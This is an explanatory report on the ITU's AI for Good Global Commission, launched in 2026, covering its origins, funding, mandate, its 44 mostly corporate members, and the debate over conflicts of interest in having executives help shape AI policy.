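# The AI for Good Global Commission: the UN telecommunication agency's 2026 panel of leaders and executives on AI

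## What is the AI for Good Global Commission, and how was it launched?

The AI for Good Global Commission is a panel of 44 political leaders, company executives and heads of international organisations who advise on how the world should develop and use artificial intelligence. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, launched it on 2 July 2026, and the members first met in Geneva six days later. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the President of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of the American software company Salesforce. The Commission is to meet once a year and issue "calls to action", short statements of shared priorities coupled with concrete initiatives. It has no legal power to impose duties on states or companies.

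### ITU and its AI summit

Twenty European states founded ITU in 1865 so that telegrams could cross their borders. According to ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026), the agency now has 194 member states and over 1,000 other members, including companies, universities and civil society groups.

ITU coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits so that countries' signals do not interfere with each other. Governments file plans for satellite networks with ITU, and its engineers examine them under treaty rules. In December 2025 the filings covered about 200,000 satellites, an official told member states, according to ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026). ITU also hosts the committees in which engineers and officials agree on technical standards, such as the H.265 format for compressing video. Its third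 job is to extend Internet access, mainly in poorer countries, through training, advice to regulators and projects such as Giga, which it runs with the UN children's fund UNICEF to bring schools online.

ITU is a UN specialised agency, like the World Health Organization. It is a separate organisation with its own treaty, member states, budget and elected head, linked to the UN by an agreement. The UN Secretary-General does not run ITU, and its decisions are not those of the UN General Assembly, where all UN member states vote.

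ITU began its work on AI with a conference, the first AI for Good Global Summit, held in Geneva in 2017 on the premise that AI could help with problems such as hunger, disease and climate change. According to a staff biography published by AI for Good, the organisers started a year-round online programme in early 2020, after the COVID-19 pandemic began, and added an online community platform in 2022. The platform had over 55,000 members by March 2026. The 2025 summit, together with a related UN event on the information society, drew more than 11,000 people from 169 countries.

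The 2026 summit was the seventh. ITU organised it with more than 50 UN partners, and Switzerland co-convened it. It was part trade fair and part policy conference, with robot demonstrations, start-up competitions and national pavilions alongside sessions on standards and regulation. Companies and governments sponsor the summit. In 2026 ITU introduced an attendance fee, with free entry for member states, UN agencies, civil society organisations and under-18s.

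### What a high-level commission is

In UN usage, a high-level commission is usually a group of prominent people invited to give a subject their attention and advice, rather than a regulator like the European Commission. The best-known example is the World Commission on Environment and Development, chaired by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. Its 1987 report made "sustainable development" a common phrase.

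Commissioners do not negotiate on anyone's behalf, unlike delegates to an ITU conference, who speak on instructions from a government. The texts that delegates adopt direct the organisation's work or, in the case of treaties, bind the states that join them. A president who sits on a panel like the commission can promise to press for something at home, but the panel's report does not commit the country. Prominent members offer access to ministers and boardrooms, and make it more likely that people will read the report.

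ITU had used a similar format in 2024, when it and the International Cable Protection Committee, an industry association, set up an advisory body on protecting submarine cables. That body finished its work in early 2026 with guidance that *State of the Union Address* (Bogdan-Martin, 2026) describes as practical and non-binding. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, has been ITU's Secretary-General since 2023 and is also the Commission's vice-chair.

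The Commission describes itself as "multistakeholder", a standard term in Internet policy. It means that companies, civil society, academics and technical experts take part as well as governments, without specifying the proportions. The Commission's *About the Commission* describes the members as leaders "from government, business, and international institutions", a list that leaves out civil society and academia.

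### The launch

The news site Axios was the first to report on the commission. Its article *UN launches "AI for Good" commission*, published on 1 July 2026, said that the UN and ITU were convening technology executives and heads of state, with Benioff and Kagame as co-chairs. Benioff told Axios that the group would unite "the people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy, and represent communities". He said the first meeting would focus on AI infrastructure, trust and safety, and uses in health, education, food security and disaster response. Axios was cautious about the commission's prospects because governments are far apart on AI regulation. It also listed a policymaker from Saudi Arabia among the members.

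ITU made its own announcement the next day. The text, which the technology news site ITEdgeNews reprinted with light edits, lists all 44 founding members, none of whom is a Saudi official. ITU presented the Commission as a way to connect those who build AI with those who deploy it, make policy or represent communities, while ensuring that developing countries take part.

Kagame said that "technology is supposed to be a force for good" and called for work to reduce inequality so that more citizens benefit from AI. Benioff cited both the opportunities for economic growth and the need for trust. Bogdan-Martin argued for the commission's format, saying, "No organization can single-handedly put AI at the service of all humanity." None of the three leaders announced a target, a deadline or a sum of money.

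Kagame and Benioff serve an "initial term" as co-chairs, according to Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'*. But the AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview*, the closest thing the Commission has to a founding charter, lists Bogdan-Martin as "Permanent Vice-Chair". ITU also provides the secretariat, the staff who prepare meetings and papers. The co-chairs may therefore change while ITU stays in place, which probably gives the agency more influence over the Commission's agenda than the title of vice-chair suggests. Bogdan-Martin has since won a second term as head of ITU.

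### Who decided to create it

Press reports, including the one from Axios, tended to credit the UN as a whole. The Kigali newspaper *The New Times*, in a story republished as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), called the Commission "an initiative of the United Nations" and reported that Kagame had been "appointed" to it, without saying by whom. Crediting the UN is fair shorthand, since ITU belongs to the UN system, but it could mislead readers about the Commission's mandate. The General Assembly created two other AI bodies active that summer, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by a resolution of its member states. The *Strategic Overview* cites no such resolution for the Commission, nor any vote by ITU's members.

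ITU's highest authority is the Plenipotentiary Conference, where all member states meet every four years. It could not have approved the Commission beforehand, because it met in 2022 and not again until November 2026, four months after the launch. A Council of 48 states governs ITU between conferences. The Council could have approved the Commission when it met from 28 April to 8 May 2026, eight weeks before the announcement.

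The papers from that session contain no sign of the plan. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which Bogdan-Martin submitted on 30 March, was a comprehensive account of the agency's AI work, down to school robotics clubs and an advice service for smallholder farmers in Lesotho, but the Commission does not appear in it. Bogdan-Martin did not mention the Commission in her address to the Council on 28 April either, although she looked ahead to the July summit and the Global Dialogue. The Council "noted" the AI report, according to ITU's (2026) summary of the session. None of the resolutions and decisions in ITU's (2026) document list concerns the Commission. They cover matters such as budget savings, elected officials' conditions of service, Ecuador's share of ITU's expenses and damage to telecommunications networks in three Gulf states and Jordan.

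Someone may have raised the idea in debate, but ITU restricts the minutes of the Council's plenary meetings, including the *Provisional Summary Record of the first Plenary meeting* (2026), to registered users. A formal decision would normally leave a public trace, though, and there is none in the Council's listed decisions or the Commission's own texts.

ITU's leadership most likely set up the Commission on its own initiative, together with the two co-chairs, and relied on general mandates. Member states have passed several resolutions asking ITU to work on AI, and an ITU official told the Council's administration committee that one of them, from a 2024 standards assembly, instructed the agency to support the AI for Good platform. Convening a panel of advisers fits fairly easily within that mandate. If the leadership did act on its own initiative, member states probably did not choose the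 commissioners or set their terms of reference. The published texts do not require the Commission to report to member states.

### Who pays for it

ITU has published no budget for the Commission and named no donors to it. The *Strategic Overview* commits ITU to providing secretariat support without specifying the cost. ITU's other financial papers do show how it funds comparable work.

One source is money left over from the regular budget. ITU finished 2025 with a surplus of 11.44 million Swiss francs. In ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026), Bogdan-Martin proposed putting 1 million of it into AI initiatives, including the AI for Good platform. The proposal had no budget line for the Commission. Officials told the administration committee that the money would pay for short-term staff and cover gaps between annual sponsorship payments. One committee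 member asked exactly how ITU would spend it, since outside contributions were supposed to fund such initiatives. The Council eventually agreed to use savings for short-term AI for Good staff, among other purposes.

The other source is outside contributions, which came to about 24.5 million francs in 2025 on ITU's figures (2026). Member states gave 7.3 million of this, and "Sector Members", the category through which many companies join ITU, gave 4.3 million. Some contributors pay specifically for the summit. ITU's *Extrabudgetary contributions received in 2025* (2026) includes 20,000 francs from a body called Innovate Australia for that year's event. Microsoft was one of two top-tier sponsors of the 2026 summit, and Google was a lower-tier sponsor. Each company has an executive on the Commission.

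That overlap does not show that sponsors bought seats or that their money goes to the Commission. But sponsors help pay for the event where the Commission meets, so they probably cover some of its costs indirectly. A published budget would show whether they do.

### The 2.2 billion people offline

In its launch announcement, ITU justified the Commission mainly by citing its own estimate that 2.2 billion people, a quarter of the world, are still offline and therefore cut off from advances in AI. Bogdan-Martin told the Council in April that 6 billion people, or 74 per cent of the world's population, were using the Internet by the end of 2025, which leaves roughly 2.2 billion offline.

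If anything, the figure understates how many people AI fails to reach. ITU's standard measure counts people as online if they have used the Internet at all in the previous three months, so somebody who occasionally borrows a phone is not among the 2.2 billion. Language is a further barrier, even for people who are online. In her summit speech, *Together for AI for Good*, Bogdan-Martin (2026) compared two pregnant women who ask a chatbot about swollen legs. The one who writes in English would probably get a warning about pre-eclampsia, a complication that kills more than 70,000 mothers a year. The one who writes in Kiswahili might be told not to worry, because AI systems often perform worse in languages underrepresented in their data.

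The statistic is a less persuasive reason to create a new commission. People without a connection need network coverage, devices and data they can afford, and ITU already had programmes for this. Giga has mapped more than two million schools, and the Partner2Connect coalition has collected pledges worth over 80 billion dollars. A panel on AI would have to add something to these programmes. It might, because its members include the heads of several large mobile operators that build the networks, among them MTN, Orange and Vodafone. Axios thought the Commission might have the most luck bringing AI to people without Internet access. Governments mostly agree that their citizens should be able to get online, even when they cannot agree on how to regulate AI.

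## What is the Commission meant to do?

Getting more people online is only one part of the Commission's remit, which two short texts set out. Its *Strategic Overview* has fewer than 500 words and is undated. The web address contains "2022/04", but the text must be more recent because it refers to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created in 2025. The Commission's *About Us* page adds three ways of working and three focus areas.

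The *Strategic Overview* says the Commission's purpose is "not simply to advance dialogue" but to help identify "practical pathways" that strengthen trust, support responsible innovation and enhance human capability. The *About Us* page gives the third aim as "broad-based economic and social benefits" instead of human capability. Neither text defines a pathway, but it is presumably a course of action that a government or company could follow. A pathway couldLead to economic or social benefits without enhancing human capability. For example, an AI tutor might raise exam results cheaply while leaving pupils less able to work without it.

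Paul Kagame has described the mission as ensuring that AI "does not widen existing divisions". He also said that "everything we agree to do" should lead to "tangible and practical outcomes".

### Convene, examine, advocate

The Commission convenes its members once a year at the AI for Good Global Summit. They contribute their knowledge, contacts and authority over their own organisations. ITU expects them to "engage directly" with the main technical, socio-economic and policy questions about AI. An earlier version of *About Us* also listed civil society among those taking part.

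It is hard to check whether people have engaged with a question. ITU has not specified who sets the agenda, whether a president or chief executive may send a deputy, whether it will publish minutes or whether members will confer between summits. If members confer only at summits, a proposal that misses one would wait a year for the next. Such a delay would conflict with the launch announcement, reprinted by ITEdgeNews, in which ITU promised solutions "at the speed the technology demands".

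On the *About Us* page, the Commission also promises to examine the "AI value chain", including how applications and AI agents interact with people and their data. The value chain runs from chips and data centres through AI models to the products people use. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. For example, a hospital might use an agent to manage appointments. One company trained the model, another built the application, the hospital supplied the patient records, and a receptionist is meant to catch mistakes. If the agent cancels an urgent appointment, it may be hard to work out who should have prevented it. Several commissioners run companies at different points in such chains, so they should be able to explain which firm is responsible for what.

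The Commission plans to use international data and benchmarking, scientific research, and lessons from earlier technologies as evidence. The *Strategic Overview* gives government policy on social media platforms as an example of such lessons. In *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, the policy researcher Jane Munga (2026) suggests that the Commission should also work out practical responses to the AI opportunities and risks described in the Scientific Panel's annual report.

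It is less clear what the Commission will produce from this examination. Its work is "intended to inform responses", but it has not committed to publishing any studies. The *About Us* page mentions "reports" only in an invitation to sign up for updates.

Advocacy has a more definite product, the calls to action. These must include concrete initiatives, so a statement of priorities alone would not be enough. TeleSíntese's *UIT cria comissão global para acelerar adoção e governança da IA* (2026), an article in the Brazilian trade press, instead refers to recommendations. The President of Iceland's *No one country or actor can govern artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from a commissioner's office, also gives "policy recommendations" as part of the task. A policy recommendation is usually advice to a government on which law or programme to adopt, whereas a call to action can address anyone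 and might include projects that the members run themselves.

ITU has not explained who drafts a call to action, whether all 44 members must agree to it, or whether those who agree must take part in the initiatives. If all members must agree, any government or company on the panel could block criticism of itself. Majority voting would allow bolder statements, but members who voted against a statement would have little reason to act on it.

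### Working groups and deadlines

ITU modelled the new body on the Broadband Commission, whose *General Terms of Reference for Working Groups* (2021) sets out how a commissioner's idea becomes a finished piece of work. A commissioner first proposes a working group at one of two annual meetings. Within 30 days, the group's chair must supply a plan covering its objectives, timeline and source of resources. The group should hold its first call within 60 days, and at least five commissioners or their representatives must confirm that they will take part. It then has six to twelve months to finish. Outside experts can join, provided they do not outnumber the commissioners. All commissioners see the result before publication, and a single objection can send it back for review.

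These rules make a named person responsible for each piece of work and set a date for closing it, though they cannot guarantee that a report will be good or that anyone will act on it. Neither of the new Commission's founding texts provides for working groups, deadlines or votes, or contains a measure of success.

ITU may yet add such rules. The Broadband Commission started its first working groups in 2011, the year after it was founded, and had listed 32 by 2021. Without working groups, ITU's secretariat will probably do much of the preparation, because presidents and chief executives rarely have time to draft policy papers.

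### Trust

The "AI Trust" focus area concerns "the appropriate level and sources of intervention needed to ensure responsible AI development". The source could be a parliament that passes a law, a standards body that writes a specification or a company that restricts its own product. "Level" might mean how strict the intervention is, or whether it is national or international. The Commission adds that intervention should still allow for innovation and economic resilience. This wording is compatible with very little intervention, which probably made it easier for both ministers and AI companies to accept.

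The Commission's stated goal is public trust, which is different from safety. People sometimes trust an unreliable system because it writes confidently, or distrust one that works well. The Commission says it wants to promote trust "through responsible AI", so better publicity would not be enough. But it describes its task as "examining", so it could technically fulfil this part of its mandate by publishing an analysis.

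A decision about AI agents would be more useful. In July, ITU (2026) announced a separate focus group to develop frameworks for digital identity and for keeping agents' behaviour accountable. The Commission could, for example, call for every agent that makes payments to carry a digital identity showing which person or firm is responsible for it. Governments would make this compulsory in banking, ITU's focus group would help prepare the technical standard, and the companies on the Commission would adopt it by a fixed date. This would settle how much intervention one kind of AI needs and who should intervene.

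### Access

"AI Access" covers infrastructure, skills and readiness, with particular attention to developing countries. The infrastructure includes Internet connections, data centres and the specialised chips inside them, known in the industry as "compute". The Commission speaks of "closing the infrastructure and skills gap", which is more ambitious than its language on trust. No panel could close that gap alone, and the Commission has not said how large it is or how much progress would count as success. Munga gives some idea of the scale in Africa, which has under 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity and where only 5 per cent of AI talent can get the compute they need.

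Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out computing power, and each has an executive on the Commission. Another hypothetical project that would count is a five-year agreement under which the three companies give a fixed number of computing hours to universities in low-income countries. ITU would publish how many researchers used the hours each year. This would be quicker than building data centres in dozens of countries, although it would leave the universities dependent on foreign suppliers. The agreement would also need to include training, because students who have never built an AI system will get little out of free computing time.

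### Impact

Under "AI Impact", the Commission intends to identify the global challenges that AI is best suited to address and secure the "public-private commitments" needed to speed up solutions. These commitments are the only product named for any of the Commission's three areas. At the launch, Kagame said that the Commission's success would depend on cooperation between the public and private sectors, according to allAfrica.

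ITU has collected commitments before. Its Partner2Connect coalition passed its $100 billion target in July, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). But a pledge is only a statement of intent, and someone has to check later whether the company or government followed through.

The Commission will also need to choose challenges that AI is well placed to solve. A grave disease may not be one of them if patients lack a clinic or a cheap drug. Bogdan-Martin's example of a pregnant woman who asks a chatbot for advice in Kiswahili suggests a more suitable challenge. For example, a health ministry, a mobile operator and an AI developer could agree to provide a maternal health service in that language. The developer would pay midwives and doctors to test the answers, the operator would waive data charges, and the ministry would make sure that urgent cases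 reached a clinic. The partners would publish the rate of dangerous errors before extending the service to more districts. A general promise to support maternal health with AI would not count, because nobody could tell whether the partners had kept it.

### The questions in the *Strategic Overview*

Almost any project involving AI could fit under trust, access or impact. The *Strategic Overview* is more specific about what the commissioners should discuss:

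- the potential and the limitations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots
- access to infrastructure and to reliable data in multiple languages
- whether workforces are ready for AI
- how to balance rapid innovation with transparency and accountability
- how societies should respond to unintended consequences or negative outcomes
- how the concentration of compute and data affects AI's development
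- how reliance on generative AI could affect people's judgment, learning and resilience, especially among the young

The question about concentration is awkward for the Commission's members. Nvidia sells most of the advanced chips used for AI, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft own much of the world's cloud computing capacity. A serious inquiry might conclude that governments should enforce competition law more strictly or build public computing centres, and either could cost these companies money. These companies also know more than anyone else about how the market works, so an inquiry with their cooperation could be unusually well informed.

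The question about young people could be just as uncomfortable for companies that sell chatbots. If the Commission takes lessons from social media policy, it will have to consider age limits like Australia's, which bars children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms.

### Benioff's agenda

The agenda that Benioff gave Axios before the first meeting fairly closely matches the three focus areas. Infrastructure falls under access, trust and safety under trust, and uses in fields such as health under impact. The table shows which subjects appear explicitly in each version.

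| Subject | *Strategic Overview* | *About Us* | Benioff's agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skills or workforce readiness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety | No | No | Yes |
| Health, education, food security and disaster response | No | No | Yes |
| Limits of language models | Yes | No | No |
| Data in multiple languages | Yes | No | No |
| Concentration of compute and data | Yes | No | No |
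| Effects on young people's judgment | Yes | No | No |

Benioff's version is the most practical of the three and the only one to mention safety by name. It also leaves out the questions most likely to divide the members, such as market concentration and children's learning. He told Axios the meeting would focus on areas where the group was "uniquely positioned to act together". This is a sensible way to choose projects, but it favours subjects on which companies and governments already agree. The agenda covered only one meeting, so the commissioners may still take up the omitted questions later.

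### Subjects missing from the mandate

Neither founding text mentions military AI, such as weapons that select their own targets. A reasonable explanation is that ITU is not a disarmament body, and states already discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under a treaty on conventional arms. The General Assembly likewise limited the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military matters.

The texts' silence on catastrophic risk, the danger that AI could cause mass deaths or escape human control, is harder to explain. The subject was prominent in Geneva that same week. UN News, in a story republished by allAfrica (2026), said the Global Dialogue's central question was whether AI could benefit humanity without causing "catastrophic harm". At the Dialogue, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines (limits that no developer or government should cross), capacity and transparency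 as his priorities, according to the think tank IISD. The Commission's plans cover capacity and touch on transparency, but they contain nothing like a red line.

The *Strategic Overview* refers to "risks" and "negative outcomes", which the commissioners could read as including catastrophes. They might prefer to leave that subject to scientists. But the panel includes executives from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and their companies' decisions about what to build and release directly affect the danger.

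The founding texts also do not mention human rights or the environment. They deal with work only as a matter of readiness and skills, and do not address what happens to people whose jobs disappear. ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), which civil society groups and academics signed, includes human rights, labour, the environment and international security among the issues that AI raises.

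Electricity is another gap, and it could hold back the Commission's plans for access. Data centres use a great deal of power, and Munga cites a World Bank estimate that only 53 per cent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa have electricity.

The mandate is also based on the assumption that AI should spread. The *About Us* page describes the focus areas as a way to remove barriers to AI's "full and fair deployment", and does not discuss when a school or a court might do better without it. The Commission intends to revisit its priorities as new capabilities emerge, so it could add any of these subjects later. It has not said who may propose a new priority or how the members would decide.

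## Who are the 44 members, and why do companies hold most seats?

Companies and investment firms hold 27 of the Commission's 44 founding seats. National governments hold eight, intergovernmental organisations six, non-profits two and an industry association one. These counts come from the member list in ITU's launch announcement, which is the same in the ITEdgeNews reprint and in Salesforce's copy, *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026). A Spanish news report, Insurgente's *La Comisión para la IA de la ONU nace con amplia mayoría* (2026), also counts 27 members from companies and investment funds.

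The table groups members by the post ITU listed beside each name, or the first post if there were two. The African Union counts as an intergovernmental organisation because its members are states. "Company" covers any business run for profit, including those partly owned by a state, such as Orange, whose largest shareholder is the French state. Companies are divided into rows by how they mainly stand to gain from AI, which is a matter of judgment, and a few could fit in two rows.

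| Group | Seats | Founding members |
|---|---|---|
| National governments | 8 | Presidents Paul Kagame (Rwanda), Alar Karis (Estonia) and Halla Tómasdóttir (Iceland); ministers Zhaslan Madiyev (Kazakhstan), Emma Theofelus (Namibia), Bosun Tijani (Nigeria), Josephine Teo (Singapore) and Cina Lawson (Togo) |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 6 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (ITU), Lerato Dorothy Mataboge (African Union), Alexander De Croo (UN Development Programme), Khaled El-Enany (UNESCO), Daren Tang (World Intellectual Property Organization), Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala (World Trade Organization) |
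| Non-profits | 2 | Jesper Brodin (The B Team), Father Eric Salobir (Human Technology Foundation) |
| Industry association | 1 | Vivek Badrinath (GSMA) |
| Companies: AI model developers | 6 | Andy Jassy (Amazon), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Aidan Gomez (Cohere), James Manyika (Google), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Ren Ito (Sakana AI) |
| Companies: chip designers | 2 | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Cristiano Amon (Qualcomm) |
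| Companies: AI software and services | 3 | Marc Benioff (Salesforce), Julie Sweet (Accenture), will.i.am (FYI.AI) |
| Companies: telecoms | 6 | Sunil Bharti Mittal (Bharti Enterprises), Ralph Mupita (MTN), Christel Heydemann (Orange), Mukesh Ambani (Reliance Industries), Margherita Della Valle (Vodafone), Xu Ziyang (ZTE) |
| Companies: mainly users of AI | 8 | Denis Machuel (Adecco), Lakshmi Mittal (ArcelorMittal), Cécile Béliot (Bel), Vishal Talwar (FedEx), Anthony Tan (Grab), David Schwimmer (London Stock Exchange Group), Albert Bourla (Pfizer), André Hoffmann (Roche) |
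| Investment firms | 2 | Lu Zhang (Fusion Fund), Chamath Palihapitiya (Social Capital) |

Some of these placements are debatable. The musician will.i.am runs an AI company, but he is also a goodwill ambassador for the AI Skills Coalition, a training initiative of ITU (2025). The B Team is a non-profit, but its members are business leaders who campaign for more responsible companies. Huang runs Nvidia, but he also joined the US president's council of science and technology advisers in 2026, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *Commissioner — Jensen Huang*. Even so, five company members would have to move to other rows before companies lost their majority.

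The list includes no prime minister, although the launch announcement refers to "Heads of State and Government". Of the three presidents, only Kagame directs his country's government, since Karis of Estonia and Tómasdóttir of Iceland hold largely ceremonial posts. The five ministers probably have more day-to-day control over digital policy than either of them.

### Errors in early coverage

Axios wrongly listed a Saudi policymaker as a member. Its reporter was working from an advance copy of the announcement, so the policymaker may have been on an earlier version of the list. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, then repeated the mistake, citing Axios.

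James Manyika, Google's president for research, labs, technology and society, is a founding member, although some reports have also said that Google is missing. Axios did not include him in its selection of technology leaders, which may have caused the confusion.

### What the companies gain from AI

Eleven of the 27 companies sell AI directly, as models, chips, software or consulting, and these eleven outnumber the national governments. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also rent out computing power, so they can profit even when a customer chooses a rival's model.

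The telecoms companies, by contrast, gain when more people go online and when governments subsidise coverage in places where it would otherwise lose money. Five of the six own or run mobile networks, and ZTE, the only Chinese company on the panel, makes network equipment. The industry has a seventh seat through Badrinath's GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association.

Eight of the companies are mainly buyers of AI. Adecco supplies temporary staff, Grab runs ride-hailing and delivery services in South-East Asia, and Bel makes Babybel cheese. They want AI to be cheap and dependable, so their interests sometimes conflict with those of the companies selling it. If an AI agent ordered the wrong parts for an ArcelorMittal steelworks, for example, ArcelorMittal would presumably want the agent's supplier to pay, while the supplier would prefer a contract that limits its liability.

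The two investment firms are harder to assess because what they gain depends on which businesses they own shares in, and a job title doesn't show that.

### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Three large American developers were absent at the launch: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp; and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, but Brad Smith does not represent OpenAI. The list also has nobody from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose freely downloadable models appeal to countries that cannot afford to build their own.

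Neither the launch announcement nor the Commission's website gives a reason. The companies may have declined, or ITU may not have asked them. ITU did have contacts at two of them, since the speakers it announced for its 2025 summit included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business.

The AI for Good Global Commission has said on its *About Us* page since early July that new commissioners "are set to join", but the page still named none in August.

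These gaps matter most for promises that cost money. Suppose the Commission asked developers to test their chatbots in 50 African languages before releasing them. Google and Anthropic would bear the cost and the delay, while OpenAI and Meta could carry on as before. The companies on the panel would have a reason to agree only to cheap measures, or to wait until their rivals joined.

### Why ITU invited so many executives

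ITU has not published how it chose the commissioners. The AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview* calls them "an esteemed group of global leaders" but sets no criteria and reserves no seats for any type of member. According to Insurgente, the UN argues that industry is key to closing the digital divide. That argument explains why companies have seats but not why they need a majority.

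Habit is probably part of the reason. ITU modelled the new commission on its Broadband Commission, which was also led by a president and a businessman. The Broadband Commission's *Commissioners* page lists the President of Rwanda and Carlos Slim, founder of the Mexican conglomerate Grupo Carso, as co-chairs from 2010 to 2025. Slim made much of his fortune in telecoms, so he too had a commercial interest in his panel's subject. UNESCO's head was a vice-chair of the Broadband Commission but is an ordinary member of the new one.

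ITU also seems to have started with people it knew. It listed Benioff as a speaker for the 2025 summit, will.i.am was already an ambassador, and Microsoft and Google sponsored the 2026 summit. An agency that invites its existing partners will end up with many executives, because companies can afford to sponsor events and send senior people to Geneva. This explanation is inferred from the membership, and ITU may have had other reasons.

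### The case for giving executives seats

Private companies own most of the technology the Commission wants to spread. They design the chips, train the models, run the data centres and build the mobile networks. If Cina Lawson asked for cheaper computing time for universities in Togo, for example, Andy Jassy's company, Amazon, could supply it.

Executives also know things that ministers would struggle to find out. Developers see what their unreleased models can do. Companies that use AI know where it has failed, and vendors rarely publicize those failures. Adecco's chief executive should know fairly well which jobs employers are no longer filling, which would help the Commission with its questions about workforces.

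Another argument is that executives can commit their companies. Seventeen of the 27 are chief executives, and several others founded or run their companies. A minister can reach an agreement with Huang directly instead of going through a public affairs department.

This argument is weaker for the companies that matter most to AI safety. Of the six model developers, only Amazon and Cohere sent their chief executives. Clark is Anthropic's head of public benefit. Smith and Manyika are very senior and could probably promise training programmes or free computing time, but their bosses at Microsoft and Google would decide whether to delay a profitable model. The office of the President of Iceland describes the members as "individuals from different fields", which also suggests that their promises do not automatically bind their employers. ITU reported that commissioners at the first meeting "called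 for urgent action" on trust, access and practical uses of AI, which any executive could do without committing a company to anything.

Critics could also accept that the Commission needs executives' knowledge and still object to giving them seats, since parliamentary committees question company bosses without letting them write the report. The best answer is that commissioners, unlike witnesses, share responsibility for the result. If Vodafone's chief executive signs a plan for connecting rural clinics, people will ask her next year what Vodafone has done. But this only works if the plan specifies what each company will do.

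Tómasdóttir gave a broader reason for working together when she told the summit, "No company can earn trust alone." Companies need governments and the public to vouch for them, so the other commissioners have some leverage. For example, they could refuse to endorse a project until the company accepts independent testing.

### The case against

The main objection is that executives help set priorities for rules and spending that affect their companies' sales. The Commission cannot pass a law or spend a ministry's budget, but its purpose is to influence people who can.

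Some commissioners' companies could profit from the commission's aim of closing the infrastructure gap. If the commissioners urge governments to build data centres, Nvidia sells more chips. If they recommend renting capacity instead, the money goes to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and if they put mobile coverage first, the operators benefit. A government might do better to spend the same money on teachers, electricity or small models that run on ordinary phones. No commissioner would oppose spending on teachers, but none of their companies depends on it.

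Cohere is one company whose business closely matches the Commission's agenda. The AI for Good Global Commission's *Commissioner — Aidan Gomez* calls the company "the world's leading sovereign AI company". "Sovereign AI" usually means systems that a country or organisation controls itself, instead of depending on a foreign provider. Governments are obvious customers, and the Commission may well discuss whether they should want such systems. Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind today's language models, is well qualified to join that discussion, but he would also profit if it decided they should.

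The conflict is greater on trust, where the Commission is to consider how much intervention AI needs, because six developers would be discussing how strictly governments should regulate them. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now made a similar complaint about the whole summit, telling Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, that the week had been spent listening to what industry says "good" means. Over 45 organisations and experts asked for stronger representation of civil society and academia, according to ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026).

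The membership could also undermine the Commission's goal of public trust. Common Dreams described the panel as "full of Big Tech executives" and predicted scepticism or a backlash. It cited polls in which people had little confidence in large technology companies and worried that politicians were too close to them. Even if the Commission recommended light regulation for good reasons, many people would assume that the companies had asked for it.

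Defenders can reply that the 27 companies have conflicting interests. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. Cohere offers customers a way to avoid depending on the big American cloud companies. Telecoms operators complain that technology giants fill their networks with traffic without paying for it, and the business users want lower prices from all their suppliers. Other companies would therefore oppose a proposal that favoured one of them too openly. Governments have interests too, and a minister who hopes to attract a data centre may be as reluctant as any executive to offend Nvidia.

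This is a good answer to the fear that one company will take over the Commission, but it works less well when the companies want the same thing. Few AI sellers would benefit from strict liability for accidents, or from advice that schools should use less AI. The companies also have financial ties. For example, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Salesforce have all invested in Anthropic. If the Commission decided by majority vote, companies could pass a proposal without anyone else's support.

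The case for including executives is therefore strongest on access and impact, where projects depend on companies' contributions, and weakest on trust, where rules would restrain those companies. The Commission could let companies design joint projects while members who do not sell AI draft its advice on regulation, but ITU has not announced such a division.

### Salesforce as an example

Salesforce sells businesses software for keeping track of customers and, increasingly, AI agents that deal with them. Its main agent product is Agentforce. An airline might use it to rebook passengers after a cancelled flight, or a city council might use it to answer questions about rubbish collection.

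Benioff therefore has first-hand knowledge of a subject the Commission plans to examine. His company can see which tasks customers give to agents, how often a human has to step in and what goes wrong. As chair, chief executive and co-founder, he can also commit his company more easily than most commissioners can commit theirs. The AI for Good Global Commission's *Co-Chair — Marc Benioff* credits him with co-founding Pledge 1%, a movement whose members give away 1 per cent of their equity, products and employees' time. More than 20,000 companies have adopted the model. This counts in his favour because he has persuaded other businesses to make a numerical commitment, but the number of companies that joined does not show how much they gave.

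His commercial interest is just as clear, because the Commission he co-chairs plans to study almost exactly what Salesforce sells. The Commission says it will explore how "people, data, digital applications and AI agents work together". Salesforce describes its own business as "integrating humans, agents, apps, and data on a trusted, unified platform". Both lists contain the same four things, but anyone writing about AI agents might mention all four, and there is no evidence that Salesforce drafted the Commission's text.

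"Trust" is also part of Salesforce's sales pitch. The company lists the Commission's launch among its news about trust, alongside its January 2026 research headlined "trust is the key to scaling agentic AI", meaning that customers will buy more agents if they trust them. Benioff made much the same point at the launch. Carey (2026), in *Salesforce CEO Co-Chairs Global AI Commission*, notes that he has talked about responsible AI in these terms for years. This suggests that he did not adopt the theme for the launch, but it also makes his public argument hard to separate from his company's marketing.

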